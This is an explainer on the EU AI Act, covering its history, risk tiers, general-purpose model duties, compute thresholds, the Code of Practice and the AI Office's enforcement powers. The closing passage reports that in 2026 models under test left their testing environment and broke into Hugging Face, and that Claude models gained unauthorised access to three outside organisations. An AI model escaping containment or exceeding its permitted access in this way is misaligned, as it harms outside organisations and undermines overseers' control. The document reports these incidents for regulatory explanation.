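# The European Union's AI Act, AI Office and rules for general-purpose AI

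## What the AI Act is and how it was made

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages that run until August 2028. Most of it resembles product-safety law in that it attaches duties to particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, with stricter duties where the possible harm is greater. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

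The Act places most duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing on the market means making the system or model available in the EU for the first time. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional work. If a bank buys credit-scoring software, the bank is the deployer and the software company is the provider. An American or Chinese company that sells into the EU has the same duties as a European one.

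An EU regulation binds people and companies in every member state directly, without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, each decide what changes they want. Their negotiators then look for a compromise, with the Commission's help, in closed meetings called trilogues. Parliament and the Council must both adopt the same text before the regulation becomes law.

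### From guidelines to a draft law

The EU's AI policy began largely as industrial policy. In April 2018 the Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a communication (a policy paper without legal force). It aimed to raise public and private investment in AI to at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and promised an ethical and legal framework. Under the Coordinated Plan of December 2018, national governments were to write their own AI strategies and work together on research, data and skills.

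The Commission sought advice on ethics from a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, set seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The guidelines were voluntary, but the AI Act later made human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency legal requirements for high-risk systems, under nearly the same names.

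The experts had also pointed to gaps in existing law. Civil society groups wanted binding obligations, and some companies preferred a clear law to uncertainty. The Commission changed course and proposed binding rules for high-risk AI in its White Paper of February 2020. An application would count as high-risk if both its sector and its particular use were risky. The Commission made an exception for recruitment, which it wanted to treat as high-risk in every sector. The draft law of 21 April 2021 replaced the sector test with lists of products and uses, and added bans and a scale of fines.

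### The dispute over foundation models

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A large language model has no single purpose, so it had no clear place in the scheme. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and largely left the Commission to decide later how to treat general-purpose systems.

Parliament had another half-year to react. Its position dates from 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online, a guide to EU policy documents. It put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", then the usual term for general-purpose models. Developers would have had to assess and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have had to involve independent experts, check their training data and register each model in an EU database. Developers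 of generative models would have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

Within weeks, more than 150 executives, from Siemens and Renault among others, warned in an open letter that Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness without dealing with the real risks. In November 2023, near the end of the trilogues, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no sanctions at first. The three governments argued that risk arises when someone applies AI to a task, so the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. They also had to consider Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which were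 among the EU's best hopes of competing with American developers and wanted the law to concentrate on applications.

Civil society groups and a number of AI researchers answered that a defect introduced when a model is trained spreads to every product that uses the model. The firm selling the product usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, so a law on applications alone would hold the wrong company responsible. They added that voluntary codes had done little to restrain social media companies. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, worried that if model developers had no obligations, their customers would bear the cost of compliance.

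The disagreement was mainly about who can control a risk, and each side was partly right. Whether a language model treats job applicants fairly depends partly on what a recruiter asks it to do, which its developer cannot foresee. But a bias the model learned in training is hard for anyone except the developer to remove.

Spain, which chaired the Council's work in that half-year, had suggested tiered duties in October. The deal reached on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks, kept binding rules for models and split them into two levels. Every provider of a general-purpose model must meet documentation and copyright duties, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the models' capabilities could cause. France, Germany and Italy got part of what they wanted, because providers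 can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. France kept its reservations until 2 February 2024, when the ambassadors of all the member states approved the text.

Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Act was signed on 13 June and published on 12 July. It entered into force twenty days after publication.

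### The risk tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers the practices that Article 5 prohibits, of which the Commission counts nine. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in ways that are unrelated or disproportionate. Another is emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The newest prohibition, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

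High-risk systems are legal under strict conditions. Article 6 gives two routes into this tier:

- **Products.** An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. AI that guides a surgical robot is an example, and so is a safety component in a lift.
- **Uses.** Annex III names sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software that scores exams falls here, as does software that decides whether someone is creditworthy.

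An Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk label under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement and register the system. An Annex III system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, is always high-risk.

Article 50 sets transparency duties. The provider of a customer-service chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The provider of an image generator must mark its output so that software can detect it as artificial. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, carries almost no duties. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, and the amended law adds that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

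The tiers overlap, and the same technology can fall into different tiers depending on where it is used. Emotion recognition is illegal in an office, except for medical or safety reasons. If a shop uses it to study customers, it is high-risk, and the shop must also tell the people exposed to it.

### What high-risk status requires

The provider carries most of the work. Before selling a high-risk system, and for as long as it remains in use, the provider must:

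- run a risk-management process and test the system against the risks it finds;
- use training and testing data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- give deployers instructions that explain the system's limits, and design it so that a person can oversee it;
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
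- keep a quality-management system, assess the system's conformity with the law and, for most Annex III uses, register it in an EU database;
- monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.

For most Annex III uses, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. Only biometric systems may need a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved. In most cases, therefore, no outsider has to examine a hiring or exam-scoring tool before it goes on sale, which critics of the Act object to. Providers that follow harmonised standards, European technical standards written for the purpose, are presumed to comply.

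Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use an Annex III system, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of these public services. The deployer describes how, how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong, including how someone can complain. It then sends the results to the national supervisor. The duty does not cover most private employers, even when they use AI to choose whom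 to hire.

The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. It also excludes systems and models intended solely for scientific research and development. Nor does it apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This last exclusion matters for incidents inside AI laboratories, where a model may cause problems before its release.

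### A CV-screening tool, step by step

A software firm in Lyon pays an American developer for access to its language model. The firm builds a CV-screening tool on the model and sells it to a Spanish retail chain. The tool scores each application and shows recruiters the top five.

The retailer's tool for ranking job applicants is legal as long as it avoids the practices banned by Article 5. A feature that read applicants' emotions from video interviews would be banned, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices extend the workplace ban to recruitment. Annex III expressly covers the filtering of job applications, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's account of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance treats almost exactly this kind of tool as high-risk, even where recruiters can override the ranking,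 because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. According to the same guidance, a simpler product that only sorted information from CVs into a searchable database could be exempt. If the tool also chatted with applicants, the transparency duties would apply as well.

**The American developer** is the provider of a general-purpose AI model and owes the separate duties of that role. Article 25(4) also requires it to have a written agreement with the Lyon firm on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI or the Omnibus, made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models. It is less clear how the Lyon firm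 would obtain such an agreement if it downloaded a free model whose developer did not know the firm existed.

**The Lyon firm** is the provider of a high-risk system, so it has every duty listed above. It may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects especially strictly, to check whether the tool disadvantages people of a particular ethnic origin. Article 4a allows this if no other data would do and the firm keeps the data under tight security and deletes them afterwards.

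**The retail chain** is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists what it owes:

- It must follow the provider's instructions and put competent people, with real authority, in charge of oversight.
- It must make sure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- It must keep the tool's logs for at least six months, and stop using the tool and alert the authorities if it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk.
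- It must tell applicants that it uses the tool on them. If it also used the tool on its own staff, for promotions say, it would have to inform them and their representatives beforehand.

As a private retailer it owes no fundamental rights impact assessment. A public hospital that bought the same tool would.

These roles can change. If the chain had set up an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants instead of using the Lyon firm, it would have turned a general tool into a high-risk system and become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the chatbot's maker would then have to give the chain documentation, technical access and information about known failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. An employer would therefore do well to read the terms of service first.

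**Supervision** is split between the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the national market surveillance authorities that each member state designates. The AI Office supervises the American developer's model, while the national authorities supervise the tool and the way the retailer uses it. If the American developer had also made the CV tool, the AI Office would supervise both, but the retailer would still be under its national authority. The AI Office also supervises tools that are part of a very large online platform. A ranking feature inside LinkedIn, which the Commission designated as such a platform in 2023, would be a likely example. A national authority that suspects a breach in an area the AI Office supervises can ask it to act, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will.

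A rejected applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority and can ask the retailer to explain the tool's part in the decision. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the amended text, lists both rights and the maximum fines, which are €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches and €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices. For large companies, the higher figure applies. A national equality body that needs the tool's documentation for its work can also obtain it through the market surveillance authority.

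As of December 2026, most of this has not yet taken effect. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for hiring tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and until then applicants have to rely mainly on data protection and anti-discrimination law. Some tools may be exempt for longer. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that if one copy of a system is lawfully sold before the start date, later copies also stay outside the high-risk rules unless the design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Lyon firm's exemption could be brief, since replacing the language model under its tool would probably count as a significant change.

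### When the rules apply

The dates below follow Articles 111 and 113 as the Omnibus amended them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same stages. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated EUR-Lex text, which includes the deadline for older models.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
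| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models; rules on national authorities, EU governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; the AI Office's power to enforce the model rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for content generators on the market before 2 August 2026 |
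| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025; at least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing scheme) available to every member state |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

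## Rules for general-purpose AI models and the Code of Practice

Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act set the duties of companies and others that provide general-purpose AI models. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, regardless of which products use them.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality". The model must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and other companies must be able to build it into many different systems. The definition contains no test that a company could run on its own model, so the European Commission supplied one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). Under the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training compute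 is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, used to train a model.

Developers typically use about 10²³ FLOP to train a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns. The consultation draft had proposed a figure of 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its reference examples, models that universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

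The test is only indicative. A speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP passes it but is not a general-purpose model, because it performs only one task. A model below the threshold still qualifies as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A provider can place a model on the market through a download, an online interface or a chatbot. The Commission also counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A bank that trained its own model and used it to decide on loans could therefore be a provider without selling the model.

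### What every provider owes

Article 53 gives all providers four duties:

- They must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request.
- They must tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do and how to integrate it.
- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- They must publish a summary of the content they used for training.

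Article 54 adds that a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out. The copyright policy must explain how the provider finds and respects those opt-outs. The training summary follows a Commission template and lists the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains. A newspaper can use the summary to learn that a provider scraped its site, but a novelist usually can't learn from it whether a particular book was in the data.

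Open-source providers are exempt from both documentation duties and from appointing a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary, because published weights (the model's learned parameters) reveal little about the training data. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research, charge for commercial use or require a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences require a separate licence for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions.

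The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it ranks with ChatGPT and Claude. Meta did not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). If the model is as capable as Meta claims, it very probably has systemic risk in the legal sense, and publishing the weights would not exempt Meta from any of these duties.

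### Systemic risk

Article 51 covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Because providers allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

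The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results or forecasts. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument and end if the Commission accepts it, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

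The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, types of input and output, benchmark results and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

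### Two models compared

For some large "dense" language models, in which every parameter helps to process every token, the Commission's guidelines offer a simple estimate of training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. The two models below are hypothetical new models with roughly the published dimensions of Meta's dense Llama 3.1 models from 2024.

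| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Status | General-purpose | General-purpose, presumed systemic risk |
| Provider's duties | Articles 53 and 54 | Articles 53 and 54, notification, Article 55 |
| Open-source exemption | Available | Not available |
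| Further training that makes a modifier a provider | More than 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | More than about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The smaller model's developer could use another 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before reaching the threshold. The total includes later training by the same company and the computation it uses to generate private synthetic training data, including data it discards.

The last row applies the one-third rule, under which a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the larger model, that means training on about 5.2 trillion further tokens, far more than a firm would need to adapt a chatbot to its own documents. A company that exceeded that threshold would have to document only its own changes and data under Article 53. But because the original model has systemic risk, the company would also have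 to notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties for the modified model.

If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For the larger model this is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1.4 trillion tokens. For the smaller model it is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which lowers the figure from 5 trillion tokens to about 80 billion. A developer's customers can therefore take on duties because the developer kept its training compute secret.

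### ESM3 and the case for compute thresholds

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3 could help someone make a biological weapon, yet falls into a gap between the Act and the guidelines.

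They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They did not test these judgements experimentally, and other researchers they cite doubt that current biological tools add much real-world risk.

The legal argument that ESM3 is a general-purpose model is stronger. Under a recital (an explanatory paragraph) in the Act, models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training count as general, and ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences as a type of input. However, the guidelines use human language as a criterion and give models of physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose. The Commission also cannot simply designate ESM3 as a systemic risk, because that label applies only to general-purpose models.

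Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version, which anyone can download, but this number looks wrong. Their figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens yield about 6.5 × 10²¹, well below the 10²³ threshold. The higher number probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, which users can reach only through the company's filtered online service. The downloadable version therefore seems to fail both parts of the Commission's test, and dropping the language requirement alone would not make it qualify.

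Under the guidelines, a versatile model can still qualify as general-purpose without meeting the test. It is unclear whether performing many tasks within protein science makes a model versatile. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to decide that it does, designate ESM3 and rewrite the guidelines. They also suggest using export controls or biotechnology law, and amending Article 51 so that a specialised model can be classified as having systemic risk. The amendment would resolve the question but take much longer.

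Compute is useful as a measure mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using compute for now because providers have to track it anyway. It points out that benchmarks go out of date quickly and lack common standards, though it also argues that companies should have the option of a test based on capabilities.

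However, compute measures the effort that goes into a model rather than its ability. Better methods produce the same capabilities with less compute. A small model can also learn from a large one's outputs (distillation), and the Commission does not count the compute that went into the large model. Estimates may be off by 30%, so a company could in good faith report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that is over the threshold. Outsiders can seldom check these figures. In November 2026, several civil society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about compute and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

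Compute is a reasonable way to decide which models the AI Office should look at first, but it does not reliably show which ones are safe to ignore. For risky models below the compute threshold, the Act depends on the Commission's willingness to designate them.

### How the Code was drafted

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in details that Article 55 leaves open, such as what counts as an adequate evaluation and how soon "without undue delay" is. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting in four working groups, and nearly 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and public authorities contributed. Drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. This was three weeks before the duties took effect (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

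Copyright was one source of conflict. Organisations of authors and publishers complained that the third draft weakened their existing rights, while developers thought its demands went beyond the law. In the final version of the copyright chapter, signatories promise to respect robots.txt, a file that lists what automated crawlers should not access. They also promise to avoid known piracy sites, to reduce the risk of infringing output, to accept complaints and not to bypass paywalls.

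The choice of risks was just as contentious. The third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that providers must assess to an optional list, a change that civil society groups opposed. Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the draft neglected threats to reliable information. Technology companies resisted compulsory testing by outsiders. The final text keeps outside testing but allows exceptions.

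### The Safety and Security chapter

This chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. If the developer of the 405-billion-parameter model signed it, the process would run as follows.

The company writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will assess risks, which risks it will accept and who is responsible. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles that the company must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the controls work.

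When identifying risks, the company must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and describe how each risk could lead to harm.

The company evaluates the model with benchmarks, simulated attacks and, where useful, studies of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. Independent evaluators must take part unless the company cannot find a qualified one or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to another model that has already met the Code's requirements. The second exception requires detailed knowledge of the other model, so companies can mostly use it only when that model is also theirs. The company uses the results to help estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.

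The company compares its risk estimates with its acceptance criteria, which are limits it set beforehand in terms of measurable capabilities, and leaves a safety margin. It may proceed only if every risk is acceptable. Setting the limits beforehand makes it harder to loosen them just before a launch, but the company chooses them, so two competitors could accept quite different levels of risk and both comply.

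If a risk is too high, the company must reduce it or withhold the model. It might filter the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor users or restrict access. It must also protect the model's weights from thieves and its own staff. Then it assesses the risks again.

The company sends the AI Office a model report by the release date, covering the tests, the safeguards and the reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable. The office can extend the deadline by up to 15 working days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. The company updates its reports on the most capable models at least every six months. It publishes at most a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

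**Incident reporting.** The deadlines run from the moment the company learns that its model was, or probably was, involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

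Updates follow at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that on 1 August 2025 the Commission named 26 companies as the first signatories. By September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, without explaining the difference. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed despite concern that the Code could slow product approvals and expose trade secrets.

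Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts would harm innovation.

Meta refused to sign the Code, as the news site PPC Land reported. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code is more detailed than the Act, but it disclaims any new legal obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out, and Meta can comply with the Act by other means. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either.

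The European Commission expects providers that do not sign the Code to explain how their own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may count that in their favour when setting a fine. Signing does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that harmonised standards would. Until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

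### How models measure up

Much of the evidence on compliance comes from the companies themselves. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) summarises an account OpenAI published in July 2026 of how its safety work aligns with the Code. The Systemic Risk Index, from the group EuroSafeAI and several universities, is an attempt to test models from outside the companies.

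*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) bases its index on 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted under the Code's four compulsory risks. It reports results for 18 models from nine providers. Because models may have seen public benchmarks in training, the score uses only rephrased versions of the items and longer scenarios that place the same request in a realistic job. Two language models graded most of the open-ended answers.

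Higher scores, out of 100, mean safer behaviour. Anthropic came first with 73.5 (a B+), followed by OpenAI with 67.5, xAI with 59.6, Z.ai with 59.3, Google with 50.9, Alibaba with 48.3, Meta with 33.9, DeepSeek with 31.6 and Mistral AI with 17.9 (an F+). These grades appear to reflect each model's worst answer to each item. Counting only the worst answers, rather than averaging all of them, lowered scores by 15 to 37 points, so many models that usually refuse a harmful request will accept some version of it.

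Whether a provider signed the Code is a weak predictor of its score. The four providers that signed the full Code average 52, and the four that signed none of it average 43. But Mistral AI had the lowest score despite signing the full Code, and Z.ai scored higher than Google without signing any of it.

The grading has weaknesses. Both grader models come from the two top-ranked companies, although in a sample of fewer than 100 answers they agreed with human graders almost as well as the humans agreed with each other. People also checked 96 rewritten items and found that 83% still tested the original harm. Only 67% of the manipulation items did, so the manipulation scores are less reliable.

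The index also mainly measures how a model responds to dangerous requests, and a weak model that agrees to help may be less dangerous than a strong one that usually refuses. Emmerson and colleagues let users adjust for this by combining the safety score with a capability score, so the ranking depends partly on a setting the user chooses. At equal weights, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets about 57, while one with scores of 50 and 20 gets about 63 and ranks higher.

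Emmerson and colleagues do not present the index as a measure of legal compliance. A company could score well and still break the law by failing to notify the Commission, protect its model's weights or report an incident. Nor does a low score prove a breach, since neither the Act nor the Code sets a minimum benchmark result. Some of the models may not be subject to Article 55. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the threshold for presumed systemic risk.

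## The AI Office and its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the final votes on the Act, and placed it inside DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy, rather than making it an independent agency. The Office answers to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, and the Commission takes the formal decisions, including fines. Lucilla Sioli, a Commission official, became the Office's first director in 2024. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the Office's lead scientific adviser.

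Published staff numbers vary because they count different groups. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July 2026, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. This is probably the safety unit, or most of it, counted on a different date. Three days later, McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 are new posts, the Office will have about 180 staff, most of whom work on something other than the safety of the most advanced models.

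Three bodies advise the Office. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, coordinates how national authorities apply the Act. The Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts warns the Office of systemic risks and advises it on classifying and evaluating models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The Advisory Forum contributes the views of industry, civil society and academia.

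Besides models, the Office supervises systems that belong to a very large online platform or search engine, and most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model. The EU's Omnibus leaves some systems to national authorities even if the same company makes the model: AI related to Annex I products, AI for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

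### Powers since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the Office could only ask model providers to cooperate. That spring, governments were worried about models that could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one such model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while EU institutions were still pressing Anthropic for access to another, Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that the regulators depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

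The Commission can now compel providers. Christoph, in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), sets out the powers roughly in order of severity:

- **Information requests (Article 91).** The Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** If that information is insufficient, or the Scientific Panel issues a formal alert about a systemic risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The provider must give them access.
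- **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Binding commitments (Article 93(3)).** A provider can offer to deal with a systemic risk in its own way. The Commission can make the offer legally binding and take no further action, much as it does in competition cases.
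- **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Christoph also gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that withhold information or access. But Article 101 sets the same limits for these failures as for breaches of the main duties. The lower figures are in Article 99, for misleading answers to national authorities and notified bodies.

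Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, the Commission can ask for a model's weights, source code, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have in order to evaluate it. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, because the provider could otherwise learn the tests and prepare its model for them.

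Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which may not exceed 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each information request restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

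The Office has also opened three channels for reports. Anyone can use the Complaint Tool to report a provider whose AI systems the Office supervises. People who work with providers of systems or models can use the Whistleblower Tool, and companies that build on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider through a separate channel. The Office promises to treat all these reports confidentially.

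### From the summer incidents to the December report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had left their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 30 July Anthropic said that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests that were not supposed to involve real systems. The next day, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission before going public (Foo, 2026).

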